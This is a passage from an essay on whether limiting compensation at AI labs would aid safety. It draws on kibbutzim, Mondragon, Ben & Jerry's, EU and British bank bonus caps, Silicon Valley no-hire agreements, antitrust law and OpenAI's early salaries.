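The effect of pay compression on safety would depend on which researchers had the best outside offers. If competitors paid most for people who make models more powerful, the lab would be left with a larger share of safety researchers, which some advocates of limits might welcome. But the lab might also fall behind technically, leaving its safety researchers without the most advanced models to study. If competitors wanted the best safety researchers just as much, the lab would lose them too.

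None of this counts against level-based pay when the pay is high, as Anthropic's is for many technical jobs. The nurses' pay scale did harm where it was far below local wages.

### Specialists who stay

The American government employs many specialists despite its pay. About 10% of its staff have a doctorate or professional degree, compared with 4% in the private sector. *Public Employment Redux* (Garibaldi, Gomes and Sopraseuth, 2020) found that American government employers hire a larger share of educated workers than private employers do, even within the same industry, and in two thirds of detailed occupations.

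Some of these workers have more education than their jobs require. Garibaldi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which some educated people take unskilled work. The government pays well for such work, so a graduate may reasonably prefer a secure clerical job there to a private one. Counting degrees therefore overstates how well the government attracts people for its most difficult jobs.

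But other specialists seem to accept a real loss. The wage gap for people with doctorates or professional degrees is about $25 an hour, or $52,000 a year for a full-time job. Job security cannot explain why they accept it, because people with this much education were equally unlikely to be out of work after losing a job in either sector. Pensions may be part of the reason. In a 2021 survey, 78% of all federal employees said the pension had influenced their decision to take the job. But someone who joins at 26 has to stay for 31 years to qualify for an immediate pension, and most people leave sooner. One study that the Congressional Budget Office cites found that raising salaries kept more staff per dollar than spending on pensions.

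That leaves two main explanations. Either these specialists value the work enough to give up $52,000 a year, or many of them could not earn the private average because those who could earn it have already left. Weisbrod and Goddeeris disagreed in the same way about public interest lawyers. The wage comparison cannot show which explanation is right, but Borjas's findings suggest that at least some of the most skilled people did leave.

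Even if federal specialists give up the whole gap in order to serve the public, it is small by the standards of AI. A researcher who turned down $3 million a year for a job at the federal ceiling would give up $2.8 million, more than 50 times that gap. The federal evidence suggests that many specialists will accept a discount of about a quarter, but it gives no reason to think that many would accept 90%.

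### Special rates

Governments often make exceptions when a pay rule causes shortages. American agencies can get permission to pay special rates for occupations or places where they have trouble hiring or keeping staff. These rates help most in the middle of the scale because they are subject to the same ceiling as regular salaries. They can raise a junior engineer's salary but not that of an expert who is already at the ceiling. The Commerce Department's *Special Pay Tables* (2026), for example, include ranges for Alaska in the highest pay band that start and end at $197,200.

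Managers could also get around low raises by promoting people faster, but the Congressional Budget Office found little sign of this. Raises for seniority, merit and changes of position averaged about 2.5% a year whether the general raise was 1%, 2% or 3%. In England, the government relaxed the rules for nurses after 2002 to allow more recruitment bonuses and cost-of-living allowances, but in 2008 Propper and Van Reenen still thought that public employees in expensive areas were taking a much larger effective pay cut than similar workers elsewhere. Some governments that want AI experts have gone further and exempted technical staff at their AI institutes from ordinary pay rules.

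A lab with a compensation limit could likewise allow higher pay for whole occupations, which would avoid bargaining with individuals. But the exceptions would go to the people with the best outside offers, the only ones for whom accepting lower pay is good evidence of commitment. The limit would then apply mainly to staff whom competitors were not trying to hire.

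## Organizations that limited their own pay, from kibbutzim to Ben and Jerry's

Members of some organizations have limited their own pay because they thought it right, which is closer to what advocates of a limit want from an AI lab than the pay rules governments set for American federal staff and English nurses. The Israeli kibbutzim, the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain and the American ice cream company Ben & Jerry's did this while employers around them paid market rates. All three later loosened or dropped their limits.

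### Equal sharing in the kibbutzim

A kibbutz is an Israeli community whose members own its property in common. Settlers founded the first in 1910, and by 1995 about 120,000 people lived in 268 kibbutzim. Members traditionally pooled everything they earned, including wages from outside jobs, and took equal shares, which capped the ratio of highest to lowest pay at one to one.

In *The Limits of Equality*, the economist Ran Abramitzky (2007) explains equal sharing in kibbutzim as a kind of insurance. The founders were young and had similar prospects, and none knew who would fall ill or turn out to be especially able, so they all gained by promising to share. Sharing became harder to sustain once members found out what they could earn elsewhere.

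Suppose half the members can earn *H* a year and the other half only *L*, and that the kibbutz's wealth gives each member a further benefit worth *K*. An equal share is then (*H* + *L*)/2 + *K*. An able member who leaves earns *H* but loses *K*, so staying pays only if

*K* ≥ (*H* − *L*)/2.

If *H* is $120,000 and *L* is $60,000, communal wealth must be worth at least $30,000 a year to each member. If *H* rises to $160,000, the minimum becomes $50,000, and a kibbutz that offers $40,000 starts to lose its most able members even though nothing inside it has changed. Abramitzky's formula includes only money, but commitment would have the same effect as communal wealth. With *H* at $160,000, a member who values kibbutz life at $20,000 a year would stay for $30,000 of communal wealth.

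The kibbutzim deliberately made leaving expensive. Members did not own their houses, had no savings, and had nothing to inherit from their parents. As Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house." The kibbutzim also limited members' options outside the kibbutz. For many years they did not allow college education, and when they began to in the 1970s, they permitted useful subjects such as agronomy but not law.

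### Who left and who came

In *The effect of redistribution on migration*, Abramitzky (2009) linked individuals' answers to the 1983 and 1995 Israeli censuses to see who left kibbutzim while all of them still shared equally. Of 1,577 members aged 21 to 54 in 1983, 343 (22%) had left by 1995. Members with at least a high school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave than others. Those in academic or managerial jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and those in low-skilled jobs were over 9 points less likely.

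In the city, the leavers earned more than city natives with similar characteristics in the census, so they probably had abilities that a census does not record. Educated people everywhere leave villages for cities, but this pattern was stronger in kibbutzim than in other rural areas. The total share of people who left was lower in kibbutzim, though, which suggests that the cost of leaving held many back.

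The newcomers resembled candidate D in the earlier table, who joins a low-paying lab because nobody else offers much. Only 90 of 16,789 outsiders in the sample moved to a kibbutz, and they had earned about 20% less than those who did not. The kibbutzim attracted lower earners despite screening applicants for education and skill and having them live there for a year or two before members voted on them. An AI lab can test technical ability much more closely, so weak applicants are a smaller risk to it than the departure of strong staff.

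Kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Israeli Jews in four censuses from 1961 to 1995, despite sharing equally. However, in a 2005 survey, members of more equal kibbutzim rated their community's work ethic lower than members of less equal ones did, even when the kibbutzim were similarly wealthy. They rated their social life higher.

### Wealth and ideology after the crisis

In the early 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily to build houses and factories. In 1985 the Israeli government raised interest rates to stop inflation, and some kibbutzim could not repay their debts. Until then, richer kibbutzim had supported poorer ones through mutual guarantees, but a debt settlement with the banks and the government ended these guarantees. A technology boom in the 1990s raised what able members could earn in the cities.

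Most kibbutzim responded by letting members keep part of what they earned. This amounted to replacing a 100% income tax with marginal rates of 20% to 50%, according to a Cato Institute summary of Abramitzky's later work with Victor Lavy. The revenue guaranteed a minimum income for older and low-paid members. Teenagers in these kibbutzim began to get better grades and drop out of school less often. Early reports suggested that the reforms also helped keep members, but it was too soon to test this when Abramitzky wrote in 2007.

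He used the uneven effects of the crisis to compare the influence of wealth and ideology in 184 kibbutzim. A kibbutz with wealth one standard deviation above the average had a 25.8% chance of keeping full equal sharing, compared with 13.6% for an average one. Belonging to the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements raised the chance from 13.5% to 23%. Wealth alone accounted for 14% of the variation in how equal the kibbutzim were, ideology alone for 6%, and the two together for 17%.

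Both measures are rough. Abramitzky measured ideology by movement membership and votes for socialist parties, which may miss much of what people believed. He argues that the losses depended largely on luck, such as the timing of a loan, but well-run kibbutzim may also have borrowed less and kept their members happier. Most of the variation remains unexplained.

His findings on departures are less favorable to the case for a compensation limit. While all kibbutzim still shared equally, fewer people left the wealthier ones, but a kibbutz's support for socialist parties made no difference to how many left. If these findings are right, members' willingness to stay on equal pay was weak evidence of their commitment, because many stayed to avoid losing what they would have had to give up by leaving.

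Equal sharing is still declining. The number of collective kibbutzim fell from 39 at the end of 2020 to 33 at the end of 2025, about one in eight of all kibbutzim, according to the University of Haifa's annual survey (Getz and Goldemberg, 2026, *Collective and Interwoven Kibbutzim*). Seven of the 33 admit new members only on terms that include pay differences, so fewer people there will share equally as the older members die. Another four have already voted to change.

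### Mondragon's pay ratios

Mondragon is a group of cooperatives in the Basque Country of northern Spain whose workers own the businesses and elect the people who govern them. It has 92 cooperatives and about 70,000 staff, and its sales were €11.2 billion in 2024, according to *Paradojas de talento en el cooperativismo* (Echaburu Mulet, Arando Lasagabaster and Gallardo-Gallardo, 2026). Solidarity in pay is one of its ten founding principles.

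The early cooperatives allowed their best-paid members three times the pay of the lowest-paid, and the group later raised its limit to six times. When the lowest-paid members earned about €28,000, the higher limit allowed a top salary of about €168,000. Many cooperatives stay well below the limit. Mondragon University's *Information Pay Bands* gives a scale that runs from 1.4 to 4.5, a ratio of just over three. The supermarket chain EROSKI (2020) reported wider ranges for 2019, with 8.17 to one in its cooperative and 11.73 to one in its other companies. EROSKI may count pay differently from the group's rule, but its figures suggest that the limit is looser in a large retail business and looser still outside the cooperative.

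In 1991 Mondragon's managers earned about 30% less than managers in comparable jobs at conventional firms nearby. *Management Training as a Source of Competitive Advantage* (Basterretxea and Albizu, 2009) reviews research that gives low pay as one of the main reasons cooperatives struggle to attract and keep good managers. Managers may also resent earning little more than colleagues with much less responsibility, and this can matter more than the gap with outside pay. Some of the same research attributes the failure of several cooperatives to managers from conventional firms, who disliked sharing decisions with workers and undermined the system.

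Mondragon responded by training its own managers. Basterretxea and Albizu interviewed 12 people who ran its training system and concluded that it helped the cooperatives attract, develop and keep managers, though the interviewees had an interest in saying so. *Does training policy help to attract, retain and develop valuable human resources?* reports a survey in which personnel managers at 66 of the cooperatives gave a similar opinion. Neither study compared Mondragon with similar firms that lacked such training. But Basterretxea and Albizu also cite evidence that managers trained by small companies often use their new skills to get jobs at bigger ones.

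Members had other reasons to stay. They owned a share of the business, and a struggling cooperative could transfer them to another instead of dismissing them. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa (2020), in *Inter-Cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon*, argue that this mutual help made the cooperatives more competitive in good times and softened the social damage in bad ones. Even so, the group's appliance maker, Fagor, collapsed in 2013.

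Job security probably matters less to an AI researcher with several offers than to a factory manager in a small Basque town. Mondragon itself now struggles to attract and keep people with digital skills, Echaburu Mulet and colleagues report, and its competitors have raised pay most for these workers.

### The Ben & Jerry's ratio

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started selling ice cream in Vermont in 1978. Their company gave money to social causes and at first paid nobody more than five times the salary of its lowest-paid worker. In a 1994 interview reproduced in Penn State's *Compensation and Benefits*, Greenfield said the company had since raised the ratio to seven to one, which increased the top salary from $100,000 to $150,000. The founders each took $132,500.

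By 1993 the company had about $140 million in sales and had grown too complicated for Cohen, who wanted an experienced chief executive to replace him. He asked around but found no suitable candidate for about $140,000, according to Kay's (1994) column in *The Independent*, *When the raspberry ripple turned into a rocky road*. In June 1994 the board dropped the pay ratio and opened a search, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ben & Jerry’s Takes Unconventional Flavor Further With Search for CEO*. The company invited customers to apply with a 100-word essay and also hired a search firm.

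The search firm found the winner, Robert Holland, a former management consultant. He took the job in early 1995 for at least $250,000 a year, plus $180,000 in stock options and a possible bonus of $125,000, as the Los Angeles Times' *Cone Head* reported. If the company's lowest salary was still $20,000, as in 1994, his basic pay alone was at least 12.5 times as high.

Kay predicted that the change would damage the company's character. He argued that anyone worth nearly $300,000 was likely to be less gentle than the founders hoped, because a gentler person would accept Cohen's salary. This is the selection argument for a limit, and it does not account for people like candidate B in the earlier table, who are committed but would lose too much by accepting such a salary.

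Holland's record is inconclusive. According to the company history *Ben & Jerry's Homemade Inc*, he resigned after less than two years, apparently because he struggled to make a profit while keeping to the company's principles. But he had inherited falling profits, a delayed factory and a market turning away from fatty food. The low salary was probably not the only thing that had put candidates off, since the share price had fallen by almost half in the 18 months before the search.

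By 2000 the chief executive's salary was $504,848, or 17 times the lowest. That year the company agreed to be sold to Unilever, and Cohen received $41 million and Greenfield $9.5 million. The pay ratio had never applied to these proceeds, and Cohen's equaled about 300 years of his old salary. A lab that capped salaries but not its founders' gains from shares would leave the larger part of what they could gain unlimited.

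### How large a gap the limits survived

The Ben & Jerry's ratio failed when the company needed one outsider whose salary elsewhere would have been roughly twice the maximum. Mondragon's limit lasted longer, with managers paid about 30% less than they could earn elsewhere, and the group raised it in steps. *Assessing Mondragon*, a study of the group's performance, argues that democratic control makes such gradual adjustments easier than in ordinary firms. A researcher who accepted $3 million instead of $20 million, as in the earlier example, would give up 85%, far more than either company asked of its managers. None of the three limits covered every employer in an industry, which would have avoided this gap.

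The two more durable limits also came with something valuable that people lost by leaving. At an AI lab, this is usually unvested equity, but that would give staff a financial reason to resist a safety delay. Computing power and good colleagues would keep researchers without that drawback, as long as competitors could not offer as much of either. Similarly, the communal swimming pools that made kibbutz life attractive mattered less as other Israelis grew richer.

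Anything that makes it hard to leave also keeps people who have stopped believing in the mission. Each generation of kibbutz members was less ideological than the one before, partly because later generations were born there and had not chosen the life. Equal pay did not pass the founders' beliefs on to their children, even with schools designed to do so.

How the missions fared is harder to judge. Equality was part of the kibbutz's purpose, so members who gave it up gave up some of the mission, although most kibbutzim still support their poorer members. Ben & Jerry's kept a board that speaks for its social mission. In 2023, Dave Stever became the first chief executive promoted from within since Cohen stepped down, and the board's chair praised his recognition of that mission in a statement carried by Refrigerated & Frozen Foods. A press statement is weak evidence, however. In all three cases,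 it is unclear whether dropping the limit weakened the mission, because debt, growth or competition was putting pressure on both the limit and the mission at the same time.

### Experiments that left no record

These three organizations are famous, but many others that tried something similar are not. Communities that share everything are rare and mostly short-lived, and researchers seldom study cooperatives that fail for lack of good managers, so the surviving examples make pay limits look safer than they are. Nye (2020), in *The Limits of the Commune*, a review of Abramitzky's book on the kibbutz, attributes the kibbutzim's early success to strong ideology, careful rules on entry and behavior, and the special circumstances of Israel's founding, which few other organizations could reproduce.

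Publicity can also bias the record the other way. Newspapers covered Ben & Jerry's when it abandoned its pay ratio, but they don't report on a small company that keeps one for 30 years.

This problem affects the kibbutzim least, because nearly all of them started with the same rule and researchers have followed the whole movement since. The share that remain collective, one in eight, is therefore a better guide to how long such a limit lasts than the history of any single company. However, that figure leaves out any kibbutz that broke up before the surveys began.

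## Limits that bind a whole industry, in European banking and Silicon Valley

Ben & Jerry's had trouble finding a chief executive because other companies paid far more, and able kibbutz members left for cities, where they didn't have to share their income. If every employer in an industry had the same limit, nobody could earn more by moving to another employer in that industry, and displacement might stop. The European Union came close to testing this in 2014, when it limited bonuses at all its banks. A few years earlier, several Silicon Valley companies had tried something similar by secretly agreeing not to recruit one another's staff.

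### How competition for talent can reduce care

Economists have another reason to consider industry-wide limits: competition for staff can damage the work itself. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) models a worker who divides effort between two tasks. One is easy to measure, such as sales, and the firm pays a bonus of *y* per unit of output. The other includes teamwork, long-term investment and care about risk, which the firm cannot measure, so the worker does it only out of personal motivation, worth *v* per unit of effort.

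Effort on one task makes the other more tiring, to a degree γ between 0 and 1. In a simple version of the model, the worker chooses

*a* = (*v* − γ*y*)/(1 − γ²) and *b* = (*y* − γ*v*)/(1 − γ²),

where *a* is effort on the unmeasured task and *b* is effort on the measured one. A bigger bonus raises *b* and lowers *a*. If a unit of *a* is worth *A* to the firm and a unit of measured output is worth *B*, the bonus that produces the most value for firm and worker together is

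*y** = *B* − γ*A*.

Some workers are more talented, meaning that they produce more measured output with the same effort, but firms can't tell in advance who they are. A firm can attract them by offering a steep bonus and a lower fixed salary, because only a talented person expects to earn much on those terms. Competing firms do the same, and the bonus for talented workers rises until a less talented worker would gain nothing by choosing their contract. If Δθ is the difference in talent, this happens when

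(*y* − *y**)²/(2(1 − γ²)) = (*B* − *y*)Δθ.

Suppose that *A* and *B* are both 1, γ is 0.5, *v* is 0.7 and Δθ is 0.3.

| | Best bonus | Bonus for talented workers under competition |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus per unit of measured output | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Effort on the measured task | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Effort on the unmeasured task | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the model, competition cuts a talented worker's effort on the unmeasured task by a third. The firm and the worker together lose 0.06 per talented worker, and the total loss is larger if carelessness also harms the public. All workers in the model have the same motivation, so competition could lead an AI lab to neglect the search for dangerous faults even if it hired no one who cared less about safety.

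An industry with only one employer, or with employers that collude, has the opposite problem. Employers there set bonuses too low for less talented workers so that they can pay the talented ones less. Bénabou and Tirole find that total value is highest with a moderate amount of competition.

### When a cap works in theory

In the model, a regulator can solve the problem by forbidding bonuses above *y**. All firms then offer the same contract, and talented workers put as much effort into the unmeasured task as they should. This works only if firms cannot get around the rule. If they can relabel a bonus as fixed pay, the regulator can control only total pay. Firms might also offer other benefits, such as permission to do outside consulting or easier terms for quitting. If these sort workers less efficiently than bonuses do, a cap on bonuses or on total earnings can leave everyone worse off.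 A small tax on total pay always helps in the model, because it reduces what a less talented worker could gain by taking the contract meant for talented ones.

AI labs would have many alternatives to a bonus. A lab that could not pay a researcher more might, for example, shorten their vesting period or invest in their start-up.

Thanassoulis (2011), in *The Case For Intervening In Bankers' Pay*, describes another harm caused by competition for bankers, which arises even if bonuses don't distort anyone's effort. Banks bid for teams of bankers, and the winner has to pay slightly more than the runner-up would. The runner-up's bid raises the winner's costs, and so its risk of failure, but the runner-up bears none of that cost. In about 10% of the cases he examined among American-listed financial firms, the yearly pay bill exceeded 80% of shareholders' equity. He estimates that pay can raise a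 firm's risk of default by a quarter.

His remedy is a mild cap on bonuses as a share of a bank's balance sheet. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of assets employs a team that a rival with $50 billion would pay $500 million to hire. A cap of 0.8% of assets limits the rival to $400 million, so the larger bank can keep the team for a little over $400 million, well below its own limit of $800 million.

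A strict cap does harm in this model because banks replace bonuses with salaries, which they must pay even in a bad year. It is also a mistake when the regulator controls only a few of the competing banks. Taxing bonuses takes money from bankers but doesn't make banks safer, since it doesn't change how much each bank will bid for staff. In later work, Thanassoulis argued that a cap on a bank's total pay would lower risk and raise the banks' value by weakening competition for staff.

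An AI lab can face a similar problem, even though it has no depositors who might panic. If a competitor's offers force it to pay its researchers more, it needs more revenue, which pressures it to release products sooner. Limiting pay at every lab could relieve this pressure without changing anyone's motives.

### The European bonus cap

Many people partly blamed the 2008 financial crisis on bonuses that rewarded bankers for risky bets without making them share the losses. Since January 2014, the European Union has limited bankers' variable pay to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. The rule covers senior managers and other employees who can seriously affect a bank's risk, such as some traders.

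The EU's cap on bankers' bonuses does not limit total pay. If a banker has a salary of €1 million and a possible bonus of €4 million, the bank can raise the salary to €1.67 million and cut the possible bonus to €3.33 million, and the banker can still earn €5 million. Murphy (2013), in *Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union*, predicted that the rule would increase fixed pay.

In *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2019) examined the pay contracts of executive directors at 45 banks in 14 countries between 2010 and 2016. They compared 24 directors whose contracts exceeded the EU's new bonus cap with others whose contracts already complied. Before the cap, the 24 could earn bonuses averaging 4.3 times their fixed pay. After it, their variable pay fell by about €0.5 million per director relative to the others, but their fixed pay rose, and their expected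 total pay did not change significantly. The banks left the targets for earning a bonus largely unchanged.

More of the affected directors left after the cap, but not in the way the industry had feared. In the final version of their study, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023) attribute the increase to chief executives of poorly performing banks, some of whom had probably been pushed out. In the 2019 draft, experienced and highly paid directors were no more likely to leave than others, and only about 27% of the directors who left had taken another executive job.

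This is weak evidence that an industry-wide limit prevents displacement, because the affected directors' expected pay was about the same as before, so they had little reason to leave.

### Did the cap make banks safer?

The 2019 draft reported that affected banks became riskier than others after the cap, with more volatile share prices and higher insurance costs on their debt. A possible reason is that high fixed pay protects bankers from the consequences of a bad decision. The 2023 version is more cautious, reporting only that suggestive evidence shows no reduction in risk. Banks were not assigned to the cap at random, and the affected directors worked at just nine banks, most of them large and international.

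*Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers’ Risk-Taking* (Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, 2016) reaches a more favorable conclusion using a model fitted to data. In the model, a tight enough bonus cap reduces risk-taking, but delaying bonuses for longer does not. A laboratory experiment at the Bank of England also found that a cap can reduce risk-taking, though less so when bonuses depend on doing better than others. Neither study allows employers to raise salaries to make up for lost bonuses, as the real banks did.

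Britain had already tried delaying bonuses through its 2010 Remuneration Code, which made banks hold back part of each bonus for several years. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that banks' contribution to the risk of a financial crisis then rose less than that of other British companies. This result disappears when British banks are compared with European or American banks. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out, so even a rule that set no maximum may have made the jobs less attractive.

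In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Bank of England researchers Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) studied a wider group than directors, the staff who could materially affect risk at six large British banks from 2014 to 2019. When someone's bonus exceeded 175% of fixed pay, close to the 200% limit, their fixed pay grew about 5% faster the next year than that of similar colleagues with smaller bonuses, and their total pay did not grow more slowly. Banks raised fixed pay mostly through allowances tied to a person's role, which they could withdraw if the person changed jobs.

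Only about 4% of the staff were close to the limit, so the extra fixed cost was probably small. But moving pay from bonuses to salary weakened another safeguard, because banks can cancel or reclaim a bonus after discovering misconduct and must pay part of it in shares, and neither rule applies to salary. An AI lab that replaced shares with salary would remove its staff's financial interest in a fast release, but it could no longer withhold unvested shares from someone who had hidden a dangerous test result.

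### What happened when Britain dropped the cap

Britain opposed the rule while it was a member of the European Union. According to Fortune (2023), it argued that the cap would push up fixed pay and make costs harder to manage. After leaving, Britain was free to change the rule, and its government announced in September 2022 that it would. The cap ended on October 31, 2023.

The country's two financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), argued much as the government had years earlier that salaries and allowances had risen, and that banks could not cut them in a downturn or reclaim them after misconduct. They also argued that the cap discouraged people from moving to Britain, since few financial centers outside the European Union had one. They kept the requirements to delay at least 40% of variable pay for four years or more and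 to pay at least half of it in shares or similar instruments. Barclays soon allowed its senior bankers bonuses of up to ten times their salary.

*Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) compared British banks with banks in the European Union, which still had the bonus cap. In 2024 and 2025, total pay per top manager rose by about 18.7% at the British banks relative to the EU banks. Variable pay rose by 32.1% and fixed pay fell by 15.4%. Pay for other senior managers rose by less. The rise in the share of variable pay was nearly twice as large at banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013, so ten years under the cap had not removed their preference for bonuses.

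Removing the cap did not benefit the banks' share prices, although supporters had expected it to help banks hire better people. The banks' return on equity fell relative to that of European banks. De Angelis and colleagues think the cap had limited competition for staff, and that removing it let banks bid up one another's costs, as Thanassoulis's model predicts.

This is compatible with the finding that total pay growth did not slow for staff near the limit, because Sakalauskaite and Harris compared those staff with colleagues at the same banks. If the cap made every bank bid less aggressively, it would have lowered everyone's pay, and a comparison between colleagues would not detect that.

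The British evidence covers only eight banks, and some European banks had not yet published their pay for 2025. Executives may also have used the change to raise their own pay, although that would not explain why their fixed pay fell.

After the limit was removed, British banks borrowed more, and their shares became more sensitive to movements in the whole market. This increase in sensitivity was 15% to 22% of the average. The banks did not become noticeably more likely to suffer extreme losses. The removal gives some support to the idea that an industry-wide limit holds down both pay and some kinds of risk. It doesn't show that staff became less careful, because stricter bank regulation since 2008 limits what any individual can do.

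### Israel's limit on total pay

Israel's rule is harder to avoid because it applies to an executive's total pay, so raising a salary to make up for a smaller bonus doesn't help. A law passed in 2016 requires special approval for pay above 2.5 million shekels, then about $650,000, at banks, insurers and other financial companies. It also prevents them from paying an executive more than 35 times what their lowest-paid worker earns. Mondragon uses the same kind of cap, but with a much lower ratio and without the force of law.

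A 2017 study by Abudy and colleagues, cited in a 2019 draft by Colonnello and colleagues, found evidence that the Israeli cap reduced rent extraction, meaning pay above what a company needs to offer to get the work done. If executives were paid more than they could earn elsewhere, a cap could remove the excess without driving them away.

That may well be true of someone whose career depends on knowing Israeli customers and regulators, but it is less likely to be true of an AI researcher who could do the same work in London or San Francisco, or start a company. A pay cap for AI labs in one country would leave foreign labs free to offer more.

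Employers not covered by a pay limit can also change how covered employers behave. Bénabou and Tirole quote the finance scholar Mihir Desai on the years before the 2008 crisis, when American investment banks were losing their best people to hedge funds and private equity firms. The banks responded by moving into the same kinds of trading, which grew from less than 20% of their revenue in 1998 to 45% in 2006. If a law limited pay at the largest AI labs but not at small ones, the large labs might similarly set up or invest in small companies to keep their researchers.

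### The Silicon Valley no-hire agreements

Companies have also limited competition for staff without any law requiring it. In September 2010 the United States Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of them not to cold-call each other's employees. Many skilled engineers learn what they could earn elsewhere through cold calls, which are approaches to people who have not applied for a job. Apple was a party to several of the agreements, and its chief executive, Steve Jobs, had warned Google's cofounder Sergey Brin in 2005 that hiring from one of Apple's teams would mean war.

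The six companies settled at once. They paid no fine but promised not to make such agreements for five years. The film company Lucasfilm reached a similar settlement that December. The Justice Department said that Lucasfilm and Pixar had also agreed not to raise an offer to the other's employee after the current employer made a better counteroffer, which amounts to a limit on pay.

About 64,000 employees then brought a class action. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million. The judge, Lucy Koh, rejected that offer as too low in 2014 and approved $415 million the following year. Together, the settlements came to about $6,800 per employee before legal fees. The economist Matthew Gibson later estimated that the agreements had lowered salaries at the companies involved by 5.6%.

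Facebook did not join these agreements. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said in a court statement that she had refused in 2008 to limit its hiring of Google staff. By 2010 Facebook was recruiting many of them, and that November Google raised every employee's pay by at least 10%. It's hard to say how much of the raise was due to Facebook, because the government's case had only just ended the agreements. Still, one well-funded company outside such an arrangement can do a lot to undermine it.

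The companies wanted to keep staff and control costs, and nobody claimed the agreements attracted more committed engineers. Similar agreements among AI labs would reduce displacement, because fewer people would leave. But they would also make it harder for a careful lab to recruit researchers who had lost confidence in a careless one. Staff would also have less influence over their employer when they threatened to leave.

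### Why labs cannot agree on a limit

American law treats an agreement between competing employers to fix pay much like an agreement between shops to fix prices. It is illegal whatever its effects, and it can be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $100 million for a company. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department warned in guidelines on business practices that affect workers that agreements between employers to fix wages or not to hire one another's staff can lead to criminal charges. That April, a federal jury convicted a Nevada executive of conspiring to fix the wages of home health nurses. It was the government's first jury win in a wage-fixing case, after several losses.

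Agreeing on a maximum is legally no safer than agreeing on an exact figure. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against Arizona doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, although they argued that this kept medical care affordable. A safety motive would probably not help either. In 1978 the court ruled against a professional society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price because, it said, cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that the society could not defend itself by arguing that competition was dangerous. Labs would be making a similar argument if they defended a cap on researchers' pay by saying it meant nobody had to rush.

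Any lab can still limit its own pay. Anthropic's refusal to match outside offers is legal because the company made that decision alone. But a chief executive who publicly offered to cap pay if competitors did the same would be taking a serious legal risk, since prosecutors can use such statements as evidence of an agreement. A lab that limits pay alone still faces the displacement problem that a joint limit would solve.

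### How sports leagues do it legally

American sports leagues openly limit pay. In 2025 the National Football League's salary cap limited each team to spending $279.2 million on its players. The National Basketball Association also limits what a team can pay any one player, which is closer to what a lab would want for its most sought-after researchers.

These limits are legal because the leagues negotiate them with players' unions. Courts exempt such bargaining from antitrust law because unions and employers would otherwise struggle to bargain over wages. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended the exemption to a fixed salary that football teams had imposed on practice players after talks with the union broke down. College athletes had no union, and in 2021 the Court struck down limits on the education-related benefits that colleges could give them.

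In return for the limits, both leagues promise players a share of revenue. A maximum for the stars therefore leaves more for everyone else, and most union members are not stars. The limits also last because players have few other places to go. A leading American football player cannot earn nearly as much in another league, and a basketball player who goes abroad usually takes a pay cut.

AI researchers could form a union, bargain with several labs together, and accept a pay limit in exchange for stronger safety rules. But the labs would have to agree to bargain as a group, and American labor law doesn't protect the bargaining rights of supervisors, who probably include many of the best-paid researchers. Union members might also prefer higher pay to a limit.

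### A limit set by law

A government could limit pay without any agreement among the labs. American antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together for a legal limit, so labs that wanted one could ask Congress for it. No American law caps what a private company may pay an AI researcher. Public debate over AI pay has mostly been about what employers should choose to do, and in their *Nature* essay, Sanders and Schneier appeal to scientific institutions, not legislators.

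The banking rules suggest that such a law would have to cover salaries and shares as well as cash bonuses. If it limited only bonuses, labs could raise salaries, and if it limited salaries too, it would still leave out shares, which make up most of the wealth of Anthropic's staff. Shares are hard to include because nobody knows, when an employee receives them, what they will later be worth. If a lab grants $1 million of stock under a $1 million cap and the price rises tenfold, the employee ends up with $10 million and the lab has still complied. Counting the gain toward the cap would mean taking money back from people who had already earned it.

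Founders' stakes make this problem worse. A researcher who left a lab that capped pay to start a company would own a large part of it, and a rule limiting such stakes would affect every technology start-up. If the rule exempted founders' stakes, the researchers with the best ideas would have a strong reason to leave and start rival companies.

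## How OpenAI moved from nonprofit salaries to employee equity

No law caps pay at AI labs, so OpenAI's early history is the closest thing to a trial of a compensation limit. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares of its own to give staff, and it recruited researchers who had better offers from Google and Facebook. In 2019 it began giving staff a claim on future profits. By 2025, shares made up about two thirds of the cost of employing its London staff.

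### Recruiting against higher offers

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, planned OpenAI in emails that Musk's later lawsuit made public. In May 2015 Altman proposed a nonprofit that would own the technology while its staff got "startup-like compensation if it works". A month later he suggested a competitive salary plus equity in Y Combinator, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest because the researchers' gains would not depend on what they built. This would address Ghatak's mission integrity problem, since a researcher whose wealth depends on unrelated start-ups loses nothing when the lab delays a model. Musk objected that combining these shares with a nonprofit salary muddied the incentives.

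Musk acknowledged in his draft of the launch announcement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version instead described the work as difficult. On launch day, Altman heard that Google's AI lab DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers. He thought the mission motivated the whole team, but he still proposed an immediate raise. The next day OpenAI increased the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

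Some researchers gave up a lot of money. Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and he later told a reporter that the size of such offers had put him off. The women in Uganda who thought less of a job when recruiters advertised higher earnings reacted similarly.

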